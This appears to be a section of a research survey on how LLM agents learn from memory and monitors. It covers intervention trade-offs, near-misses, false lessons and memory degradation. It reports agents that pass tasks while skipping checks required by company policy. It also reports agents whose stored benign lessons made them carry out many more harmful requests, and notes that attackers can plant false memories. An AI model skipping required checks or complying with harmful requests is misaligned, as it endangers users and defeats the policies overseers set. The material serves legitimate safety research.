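
The sensitive monitor is better for an agent that fails most of the time and worse for one that rarely fails. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off as

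$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the success rate, $p$ is the failure rate without a monitor, $r$ is the share of failing runs that the monitor rescues, and $d$ is the share of good runs that it ruins. Missed warnings lower $r$ and false alarms raise $d$. The monitor helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

For the sensitive monitor, $r$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.1, so it helps only if the agent fails more than 17% of the time.

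Predicting failure accurately doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model on past runs to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. On HotpotQA, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. The best setting left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged and lowered Qwen3-8B's by about 2 points. On ALFWorld, however, warnings raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

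Even perfect predictions would have had a limited effect. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would raise it by 7 to 11. The main difficulty was how agents reacted to interruptions. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on track to succeed. More detailed warnings didn't reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with a specific explanation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57% without a monitor. The same change lowered MiniMax-M2.1's rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

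Sentry's better results fit the same formula. Ji and colleagues took 200 points where Sentry had found a problem in the agent's behaviour, and continued each run with and without its help. Without help, the agent recovered in 67 runs. Sentry's help prevented 12 of those recoveries ($d = 0.18$) but rescued 66 of the other 133 runs ($r = 0.50$). On these figures, help is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise stay stuck more than 27% of the time, and here it would have stayed stuck 67% of the time. Sentry's own model judged the recoveries, but the final task scores also favoured its help, which raised the score in 74 cases, lowered it in 25 and made no difference in 101.

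When Sentry gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a problem, the agent's WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned without Sentry. Sentry's gains would probably also shrink with an agent that already succeeds at most of its tasks, since there would be fewer failing runs to correct and more successful ones to disrupt.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying a monitor on 50 to 100 tasks before using it more widely. In their ALFWorld pilot, the monitor rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of good ones. At those rates, a monitor helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time without it. The agent failed 89% of the time, and they correctly predicted that the monitor would help. But the 56% is a very rough estimate, because the agent succeeded in only about 5 of the 50 tasks without the monitor. An agent whose failure rate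 is close to the threshold would need a larger pilot.

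## What can near-misses teach that failures cannot?

A near-miss can show that a successful method was risky, or that a failed run was mostly right. An agent that learns only from final outcomes misses both lessons. There is fairly good evidence that models can learn from runs that almost succeeded, but very little direct evidence that agents benefit from studying runs that almost failed.

### Two opposite meanings

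In safety engineering, a near-miss is an event that ended well but came close to disaster, while in much machine-learning work it is an attempt that failed but nearly succeeded. This section calls the first a near-failure and the second a near-success.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to book a room for twelve people. In four runs, it checks the number of seats and succeeds. In two near-failures, it books a room without checking, and the room happens to be big enough. The seventh run is a near-success, in which the agent does everything right until the last step, when it puts the wrong time in the invitations. In the eighth, it never finds the booking system.

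If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO, the training algorithm that compares runs within a group, therefore gives these advantages:

$$\frac{1 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73$$

Training reinforces the two careless bookings as strongly as the four careful ones. It also discourages the run with one wrong time as strongly as the hopeless one.

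Written lessons can have the same problem. ReasoningBank uses one instruction to draw lessons from successful runs and another for failed ones. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) uses both instructions to study whether lessons written by language models let chance outcomes influence an agent's next decision. If a careless booking worked, the model would get the instruction for successes and might recommend booking the same room for every group of twelve.

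### Why study accidents that didn't happen?

Safety engineers study near-misses because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Suppose an agent that books rooms forgets to check the number of seats in one booking out of 10, and the room is too small in one out of 20 of those. In 1,000 bookings, it skips the check 100 times, which leads to 5 failures and 95 near-misses. An agent that learns only from failures has 5 examples of the problem. If it also counts the near-misses as successes, skipping the check seems to work 95% of the time.

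This reasoning depends on near-misses and failures having the same causes. If most near-misses come from harmless slips, studying them could distract from the rarer mistakes that cause real damage.

People often draw the wrong conclusion from near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations and managers fail to learn from near-misses because they judge them as successes and so feel safer. In their account, a near-miss can reduce the risk people feel without changing the statistical risk. In one experiment, they showed two groups the same data on failures but gave only one group information about near-misses as well. They concluded that near-misses lead people to make riskier decisions.

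Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that how people respond to a near-miss depends on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that didn't occur tend to underestimate the danger, but a near-miss can also prompt people to act. The paper defines a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues.

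The distinction between recovery and luck is also useful for agents. When an agent reads an error message and corrects its date, the way it recovered may be worth repeating, but an agent that books a room without checking was only lucky if the booking works out.

### How often do agents get away with it?

In customer service, AI agents seem to pass tasks despite skipping required checks quite often. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts a near-miss when an agent changes a record without first looking up information that company policy requires, but still passes the task. In successful runs, a ReAct agent made 25.4% of its changes without the required lookup in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. The rate was zero in telecoms, but the audit there was too easy to satisfy to show that the agent was that careful.

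Agents with similar success rates can differ in how carefully they work. On 40 retail tasks, the PolicyGuide method passed 120 runs and an earlier system, PolicyGuard, passed 117. But 34.7% of PolicyGuide's changes lacked a required lookup, compared with 47.3% of PolicyGuard's.

Sometimes the environment prevents the damage. In one example from *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent claimed that a gift card had $200 on it, enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The model checking its actions accepted the claim, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. The database didn't change, and the run received full reward.

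*AgentLens* (2026) looked for "lucky passes" in software engineering, which are runs where an agent produces a correct patch through a poor process. These runs made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model. In some, the agent had blindly retried similar actions until one worked. However, 15 of the 122 lucky passes used an unusual but valid approach, so a low score for process doesn't always mean the agent was lucky.

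### Penalising danger before it does harm

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way for agents to learn from coming close to disaster. Lipton and colleagues had noticed that reinforcement learning agents learn to avoid a catastrophe, forget it as their behaviour changes, and then run into it again.

Their agent uses Q-learning, in which it estimates the future reward of each action. A second model, the fear model, learns to predict the probability of imminent catastrophe, and the agent subtracts a penalty based on this prediction:

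$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and the term with $Q$ is the best future reward the agent expects from there, discounted by $\gamma$. $F(s')$ is the predicted probability of catastrophe, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two routes each offer no immediate reward and an expected future reward of 10 after discounting. If one has a 30% predicted chance of catastrophe and $\lambda$ is 20, its value falls to 4, so the agent learns to prefer the safe route even if it got through the dangerous one unharmed.

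Agents trained with intrinsic fear solved simple environments where ordinary agents kept returning to catastrophic states, and the method improved results in several Atari games. But the fear model needs examples of some real catastrophes to learn what comes before them. It also needs a clear definition of catastrophe, which is easier to give for the end of a game than for a poor choice of meeting room.

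Newer methods for language models are designed to avoid rewarding mistakes in successful runs. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) removes the positive advantage from steps that caused errors, so that training doesn't reinforce them just because the run succeeded. *My FAULT* (2026) goes further and penalises errors that the model diagnoses in its own successful runs. It limits the penalties so that a success still scores above a failure, but this limit affected only 56 of 20,480 runs.

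Training can also teach a model to overlook near-misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find faulty steps. The model loses 70% of its reward if it labels any step of a successful run as wrong. This discourages false alarms, but also reports of real mistakes, such as a skipped seat check in a successful booking.

### Lessons from flawed successes

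An agent can also write lessons from successful runs that had problems. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, write a different kind of lesson for each of three cases:

- If a run succeeded cleanly, the lesson describes the strategy, such as checking the payment method before starting a checkout.
- If it succeeded wastefully, the lesson gives a faster method, such as emptying a shopping cart with one command instead of removing every item separately.
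- If the agent made a mistake and recovered, the lesson describes the error and the repair.

Their software can divide a run into parts, such as logging in and retrieving data, and write two to four lessons for each part. It then removes names and other details, groups lessons about similar parts, and merges duplicates. A lesson about logging in to a music app can then help with a payment app.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld's normal test tasks. When the agent received lessons drawn from parts of runs and selected by a language model, its success rate rose from 69.6% to 73.2%, or about six more tasks. The tasks come in groups of similar variants, and the share of groups in which the agent solved every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Among the hardest groups, that share rose from 19.1% to 47.6%. This suggests that the lessons mostly made the agent more consistent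 across variants.

The best configuration depended on the measure. With an ordinary similarity search, agents using lessons from parts of runs solved 73.8% of tasks, but they solved every task in only 57.1% of groups. Agents using lessons from whole runs solved 72.0% of tasks and every task in 62.5% of groups.

These comparisons vary how the software finds lessons and whether the lessons come from whole runs or parts of runs, but not the kind of lesson, so the gain could have come entirely from clean successes. The method also has a weakness with near-failures, because when two lessons conflict, it prefers the one from a successful run. If one lesson came from a lucky booking and the other from a failure caused by the same shortcut, the method could keep the wrong one.

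Dual-Polarity Memory, the method in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, can learn from both good and bad decisions in a single run. Under its instructions, a bad action doesn't count as a success lesson just because the environment happened to return something useful.

After every 20 tasks, a model updates two lists of up to ten lessons each, one from local successes and one from local failures. The agent receives both lists in full. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5 on 720 tasks that required finding and using several tools.

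| Lessons the agent receives | Required tools found | Calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From local failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From local successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes made its calls more accurate and its runs shorter. All three kinds of memory improved the final answers, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Using both lists of lessons raised the total cost per task to about 2.3 times the cost without memory.

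The experiment doesn't separate failures in successful runs from those in failed runs. For these tasks, the reflecting model also had to treat any valid tool response as evidence that the call was correct, so it could learn from visible errors but probably not from a risky call that happened to work.

Looking for waste in successful runs can even lead an agent to drop a safeguard. In a separate test on file operations, Dual-Polarity Memory recorded a failure when the agent checked that a file had been copied after the tool had already confirmed it. The resulting lesson was to trust clear confirmations. This saves time if the tool is reliable, but a check may still be worthwhile after finding nothing wrong in ten runs.

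### Repairing runs that almost worked

Near-successes have a simpler use, because much of the work is already correct. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, train models on mathematics problems with a method called SCOPE:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each step is correct. The first step below 50% marks the start of the error.
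3. If at least two attempts failed, the software picks one with a large correct portion and a typical length.
4. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, keeps the correct steps and writes the rest.
5. The original model trains on the repaired attempt along with the others.

When all eight attempts fail, repairing one also gives the model something to learn from. If only one attempt fails, the software doesn't repair it, because all eight would then get the same reward and GRPO relies on differences in reward.

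The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.2% |
| With the step estimates added to the reward | 37.7% |
| With whole attempts from a stronger model | 43.4% |
| SCOPE, with a weaker model making the repairs | 44.6% |
| SCOPE, with DeepSeek-R1 making the repairs | 46.6% |

Simply rewarding correct steps made the model worse, so how training uses a near-success matters. Keeping the correct steps scored 3.2 points higher than replacing the whole attempt. However, the scores for whole replacement are identical to those of LUFFY, another published method, on all six sets. The two methods may differ in other ways, so the gap may not come only from keeping the correct steps. DeepSeek-R1 also had the right answer when it made the repairs, which an agent at work wouldn't.

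Ren and colleagues measure how many failures are near-successes with

$$\text{Near-miss@}k = \frac{\text{failed attempts with } N - K \le k}{\text{all failed attempts}}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $K$ is the number of correct steps before the first error. If a 12-step solution first goes wrong at step 11, $N-K$ is 2, so it counts for $k=2$ and $k=3$ but not for $k=1$.

With SCOPE, a smaller share of failures were near-successes throughout training. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wastes less of its correct reasoning. But SCOPE also produced much longer solutions, and that alone could lower the share, because an error nine tenths of the way through leaves about one step in a 10-step solution and three in a 30-step one. The measure also counts a wrong sign in step 2 as a distant failure, even if correcting it would fix everything after it.

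*SEAgent* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that operate computers. In a failed run, it treats every action before the first error as good and the erroneous action as bad. If the first error comes at step forty, the agent doesn't have to unlearn the thirty-nine correct steps before it, provided that the model judging the run correctly identifies where the error occurred.

### Grading runs by quality

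Instead of sorting runs into successes and failures, software can grade them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, give each run a loss based on its outcome and its process:

$$L = (1-y) + (1-Q), \qquad Q = e^{-(\ell + v + r + p)}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $Q$ is process quality. The four penalties are for length relative to other runs ($\ell$), invalid actions ($v$), repeated actions ($r$), and an early first error ($p$). The table gives a made-up example of four runs at the same task, with no repeated actions.

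| Outcome | Steps | Invalid actions | First error | Quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 0 | None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Success | 20 | 2 | Step 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Failure | 12 | 1 | Step 12 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Failure | 20 | 4 | Step 2 | 0.12 | 1.88 |

The loss distinguishes clumsy successes from clean ones and near-successes from hopeless failures. It is always below 1 for a success and never below 1 for a failure, so even the worst success counts as better than the best failure.

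The software uses the loss to choose which runs to write lessons from. It also runs each training task with and without stored lessons and attributes the difference in loss to the lessons, a comparison that MemRL's scores lack.

Grading made a large difference in ALFWorld. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the quality grades with plain success or failure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in familiar rooms and from 89.8% to 79.4% in new ones. Qwen3.5-Flash's fell from 88.1% to 76.9% and from 86.3% to 82.3%. They tested both versions without another part of the method, which shows the agent successful runs from similar tasks.

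These grades help most with visible clumsiness, such as errors and repeated actions. A careless booking may have neither, and skipping the seat check makes it shorter, so it could get a better grade than a careful one.

### Do near-failures improve later behaviour?

None of these experiments shows that studying near-failures improves an agent's later behaviour. Intrinsic fear is the clearest case of learning to avoid danger, but it also learns from catastrophes. The memory methods mix near-failures with recoveries, wasted steps and ordinary failures. *PolicyGuide* measures near-failures directly, but it tests a method that guides the agent through a company's policy, not one that uses lessons from past near-failures.

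A direct test would give one agent lessons from its lucky successes and another the same number of lessons from its clean successes. Both agents would then do tasks where the shortcuts behind the lucky successes fail more often. Researchers would also have to count skipped checks, because an agent can become safer without its success rate changing much over a few hundred tasks.

### Recognising a near-failure without being told

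Some near-failures leave obvious traces. In the gift-card case, a short program could have found the rejected payment in the transcript and flagged the run for reflection. Fang and colleagues' method can also evaluate a run without an outcome signal by looking for places where the agent noticed or corrected an error. That works for recoveries, but not for errors the agent never noticed.

Many mistakes leave no such trace. In a set of airline tasks, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing any error. If an agent skipped a required check but happened to make an allowed change, there would also be no error, and the final database would be correct. Finding this kind of near-miss requires a list of the checks the agent should have made, which the *PolicyGuide* audit uses. Making such a list is practical for a written refund policy but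 harder for an open-ended request.

An agent could also compare a successful run with other runs of the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that successful runs stayed closer to the usual solution than failed ones, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful run that strayed far from the usual solution might therefore be worth reviewing. But the difference was small and appeared only late in the run, and an unusual solution may still be valid.

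In a simulator, developers can test whether a success depended on luck by changing the detail that the agent failed to check. They could cut the seats in C1 from twelve to eight and rerun the booking. An agent that reads the seat count will choose another room, while one that was lucky the first time will probably book C1 again and fail. The mid-run warnings described earlier could then draw on this failure before a real booking goes wrong.

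## When does remembered experience make an agent worse?

Remembered experience makes an agent worse when the agent follows a lesson that is false or doesn't fit the task, copies a mistake from an old run, or becomes more likely to carry out requests it should refuse. Much of this harm doesn't show up in average scores, because memory can make an agent fail some tasks while helping it solve others. The harm is also easy to overestimate, because an agent that fails a task it solved last week may have failed by chance.

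### Gain and Regression

Suppose the agent that failed to book a room for twelve people stored the lesson "don't book C1". Later, someone needs a room for six, and C1 is the only one free. The agent reports that nothing is available, but it would have booked C1 without the lesson. This is an example of memory-induced degradation, in which an agent fails with memory on a task that it solves without it.

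In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues split the effect of memory into two rates:

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M = 1 \mid B = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the agent succeeds with memory and 0 if it fails. $B$ is the majority outcome of three runs without memory. Gain is the success rate with memory on tasks the agent usually fails without memory, and Regression is the failure rate with memory on tasks it usually solves without memory.

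If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory, a Gain of 45% means that memory fixes 9 of the 20 failures, and a Regression of 10% means that it breaks 8 of the 80 successes. Memory changes the results of 17 tasks, but the score rises only from 80 to 81.

Even then, the 8 broken tasks may have failed by chance. An agent that solves a task nine times out of ten will nearly always succeed in at least two of three runs, but will still fail one rerun in ten. Lee and colleagues therefore ran their agent three more times without memory. It failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually solved before, so a memory method with a Regression of 9.7% does no worse than rerunning the agent without memory.

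The study tested an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and everyday apps. Without memory, the agent's average score was 79.5%. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful runs, raised this only to between 80.3% and 81.7%. The three methods' Gain was 7 to 14 points higher than from rerunning the agent, but their Regression was about the same or higher.

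### Why did the agent lose tasks it could solve?

Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which the agent solved a task in all three runs without memory, then failed it with one of five kinds of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged, then chose a cause for the failure.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a false lesson | 70 |
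| It applied a sound lesson to the wrong kind of task | 41 |
| It misread or misused a sound lesson that did apply | 45 |
| It followed a sound lesson but overlooked a better one | 28 |
| Nothing linked the failure to memory | 171 |

The first four rows make up 52% of the cases. In the other 48%, the agent may have failed the fourth run by chance after three successes. The counts also depend on a model's reading of the agent's written reasoning. That model could miss a lesson that influenced the agent but wasn't mentioned, or attribute an action to a lesson when the agent would have done the same thing without it.

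ExpeL derived a false rule from a successful run in ALFWorld. The agent had to examine a pencil under a lamp. It turned on the lamp while the pencil lay beside it on the desk, but the task ended only several steps later, when the agent picked up the pencil. The rule was that such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is nearby, whether or not the agent is holding it. When the agent later had to examine a vase, it turned on the lamp beside the vase, declared the task finished, and failed.

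ExpeL learned only from successful runs in this experiment, so false lessons can come from successes too. False lessons caused 31 of the 101 tasks lost with ExpeL, compared with 2 of the 68 lost with Agent Workflow Memory. Agent Workflow Memory's stored routines were rarely false, but the agent often used them on the wrong task or in the wrong way.

### Checking a lesson against its source

In the lamp case, the run that produced the rule also contained the evidence against it, but the agent couldn't see that run. Lee and colleagues address this with WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of why its run succeeded or failed, and then to the run's full record.

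The agent starts with every lesson in its context, including when each one applies. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed run. It should also look at the sources whenever one of its actions fails.

With the same lessons but no links, the agent averaged 87.0% and had a Regression of 6.5%. With the links, it averaged 90.2% and Regression fell to 4.5%, at 1.17 times the cost per task. Both Regression rates are below the 9.7% baseline, so these memories prevented more chance failures than they caused. With links, the number of tasks lost to false lessons or lessons applied to the wrong kind of task fell from 26 to 13. Links didn't help with the other two kinds of mistake, misusing a sound lesson and overlooking a better one, where losses rose from 12 tasks to 15.

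Reading the sources may not explain the whole improvement. In the household, science and crafting tasks, the agent with links often did better even when it never opened a source, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs. Perhaps the instruction to check doubtful lessons made it more selective.

Lessons from failed runs were riskier than lessons from successes, but also more useful. When the agent had only lessons from failures, without links, its Regression was 9.3% in the crafting tasks and 9.4% in the science tasks, the highest of any mix of lessons. Links reduced this to 7.1% and 8.9%. But the agent scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and it scored highest with both.

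### Copying an old run

An agent that is shown its old runs may copy them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new request resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps if the stored output was right, but otherwise the agent may repeat the error and store the new run, adding another bad example that it could copy in later tasks.

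The three agents tested were all based on GPT-4o mini. One answers questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for storing new runs.

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
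| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that pass a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every run did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. To measure how much stored errors hurt performance, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own old outputs with the correct paths, and it performed better. When the agent stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, the corrected examples helped more over time, as would happen if errors were spreading from run to run.

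Strict filtering is the most effective remedy in the table but the hardest to apply. It represents a person checking every run, which the experiment simulated by using the correct answers. Having a language model approve runs is more realistic, but with that filter the driving agent still did worse than with no new runs.

Deleting poor examples has the same limitation, because a poor judge can throw out good runs as well as let bad ones in. Xiong and colleagues tried removing a stored run once the agent had retrieved it several times with poor average results. When they judged those results against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% and on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged them, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's mistakes led to the deletion of useful examples.

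### A wrong lesson that comes back

Deleting a wrong lesson may not be enough either, because the agent's records can lead a model to write it again. Suppose the agent stores the rule "take room sizes from the floor plan". It consults the floor plan for its next ten bookings, and most of them succeed because the rooms happen to be big enough. Someone then deletes the rule. When a model next looks for lessons in the agent's records, it finds ten runs that consulted the floor plan, most of them successful, and writes the same rule again.

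Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this error reproduction. Its remedy, Anti-Persistence, is the design described earlier that stores only records and discards advice after one use. The advice may describe actions that worked, outline a plan, or warn against past mistakes. The agent can also read old runs directly.

The software chooses among these options by looking at up to ten similar earlier tasks and comparing how well each option worked. It scores each result as

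$$r = y - 0.05\,\kappa$$

where $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\kappa$ is the number of extra model calls used to write the advice. A success that needed one extra call counts as 0.95, so the agent has a slight preference for reading the old runs directly when that works equally well.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared four memory designs with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then did separate test tasks with its memory frozen. Agents without memory succeeded in 40.6% of test tasks on average. Agents that stored only lessons succeeded in 49.0%, those that stored both lessons and records in 49.3%, those that stored only records in 53.5%, and those that used the fourth design, Anti-Persistence, in 59.9%. Stored lessons were therefore usually better than no memory but worse than the records they came from.

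They also tested a version of Anti-Persistence that kept its advice for later tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved.

| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Keeping the advice was worse every time, and in ALFWorld it hurt Llama far more than Qwen. ExpeL also lowered Llama's success rate in ALFWorld, from 29.3% without any memory to 7.2%, and in ScienceWorld, from 9.4% to 5.0%. But it raised Llama's success rate in WebShop from 33.3% to 38.0%, and in ALFWorld, where it hurt Llama, it raised Qwen's from 70.4% to 88.0%.

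### Is there evidence for the loop?

These results show that storing lessons can do harm, but not that wrong lessons lead a model to write them again. A bad rule that the agent keeps reading would lower its success even if no model wrote it again. Stored lessons also take up space in the context that could hold more relevant runs.

The most direct evidence is correlational. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it didn't. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged lesson, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because lessons that the agent retrieves mostly on hard tasks will look harmful, and so will new lessons that it later uses on the same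 kind of task. The researchers also lacked the group sizes and measures of uncertainty needed to judge how reliable the gaps are.

In a small controlled test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen succeeded on 23% with no instructions, 40% with correct instructions and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between wrong instructions and none is a single task, so the test is much better evidence that correct instructions help than that wrong ones hurt.

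Cleaning up the stored lessons had mixed results. AutoRefine, a method that regularly deletes the lessons with the worst record, did worse than ordinary lesson storage in six of nine settings, although it also finds and writes lessons differently. Having GPT-5.5 check every new lesson before storage worked better, raising Qwen's success rate with stored lessons on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

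WikiTrace did well while keeping every lesson permanently, but this may not contradict the results above. Lee and colleagues built its memory once, from runs the agent had done without memory, so no lesson could influence the runs behind another lesson. It is unclear whether links to sources would still work after ten rounds of an agent learning from its own advice. Both systems keep the original records, and I think the safest conclusion from the two papers is that doing so is worthwhile.

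### Later learning that harms earlier skills

An agent's memory can also become less useful even if everything in it is true. If an agent does household chores, then moves on to web searches and spreadsheets, its memory fills with records that are irrelevant to chores. When it returns to a chore, it may retrieve the wrong records, or a model may have rewritten an old lesson to suit newer tasks. Both problems resemble the catastrophic forgetting that can follow training, though neither changes the model's weights.

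Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, measured this with backward transfer:

$$\text{BwT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{s_i^{\text{end}} - s_i^{\text{then}}}{s_i^{\text{then}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{then}}$ is the agent's score on task set $i$ just after learning it, and $s_i^{\text{end}}$ is its score on that set after learning all $N$ sets. The last set is left out because nothing comes after it. If the agent scored 50 on household chores just after learning them and 40 at the end, that set would contribute −20%.

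The agents learned from ten environments in order. The table gives the average backward transfer as a percentage.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse, which retrieves past runs | −7.0 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| ExpeL | +3.1 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| AutoSkill, which writes skills from successful runs | −8.5 | −9.1 | −6.2 |
| LifeMem | +5.7 | +3.1 | +6.7 |

LifeMem groups runs by the procedure they follow rather than by how similar the requests sound, and a model writes one skill for each group. For a new task, the agent receives the most similar runs from the same environment and the skills written for those runs' groups. For instance, one group could contain both shopping and airline runs that look something up before changing it. An agent working on an airline task would then get the general procedure without seeing shopping commands.

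The software splits a group when it has more than 50 runs and they have become too varied. It represents each run as an arrow of length 1, so that similar runs point in similar directions, and calculates the length of the average arrow:

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i\right|$$

If all the arrows point the same way, $R$ is 1. If half point one way and half at a right angle to it, $R$ is about 0.71. LifeMem splits large groups when $R$ falls below 0.95.

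The order of the tasks still mattered. With GPT-4o mini, LifeMem scored 44.1% on average when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6% when tasks came in random order. Holding back new runs until there were five of the same kind, then adding all five at once, raised the random-order score to 41.6%.

An agent can show positive backward transfer, which only means that later learning didn't damage what came before, and still do worse than it would without memory. On web browsing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.1% without memory and between 32.8% and 34.3% with the four memory methods, even though LifeMem's backward transfer on those tasks was positive.

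### Harmless experience and unsafe behaviour

Memory can also change whether an agent agrees to harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. They tested it on requests for malicious code with and without those strategies. It refused 99.4% of the requests before it had any stored strategies, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Its rate of successfully producing harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

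*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect more widely. Seven models collected experience from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests from three benchmarks. All seven carried out more of them on every benchmark after gaining experience.

A longer context could have caused this by distracting the models, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra general instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models carried out on BrowserART, a set of web tasks.

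| Model | No memory | Harmless lessons | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the content of the lessons must have mattered. According to the researchers, the change occurred because nearly every lesson describes how to get something done. None of the harmless tasks called for a refusal, so the memory contains no examples of one. Giving GPT-4o more lessons at a time made the problem worse.

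Some of the decline in safety may come from an increase in ability. Up to 39% of the household cases where an agent changed from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, happened mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of its output. Without the lessons, the agent had been safe only because its commands didn't work. The change still puts users at risk, but the agent hasn't become less willing to refuse.

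One remedy is to store examples of refusals too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents began to refuse harmless requests. Shao and colleagues tried telling the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its rate of producing harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. That is a useful improvement for one added instruction, but the refusal rate was still far below the original 99.4%.

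Attackers can also plant false memories, so a harmful lesson need not come from the agent's own experience.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

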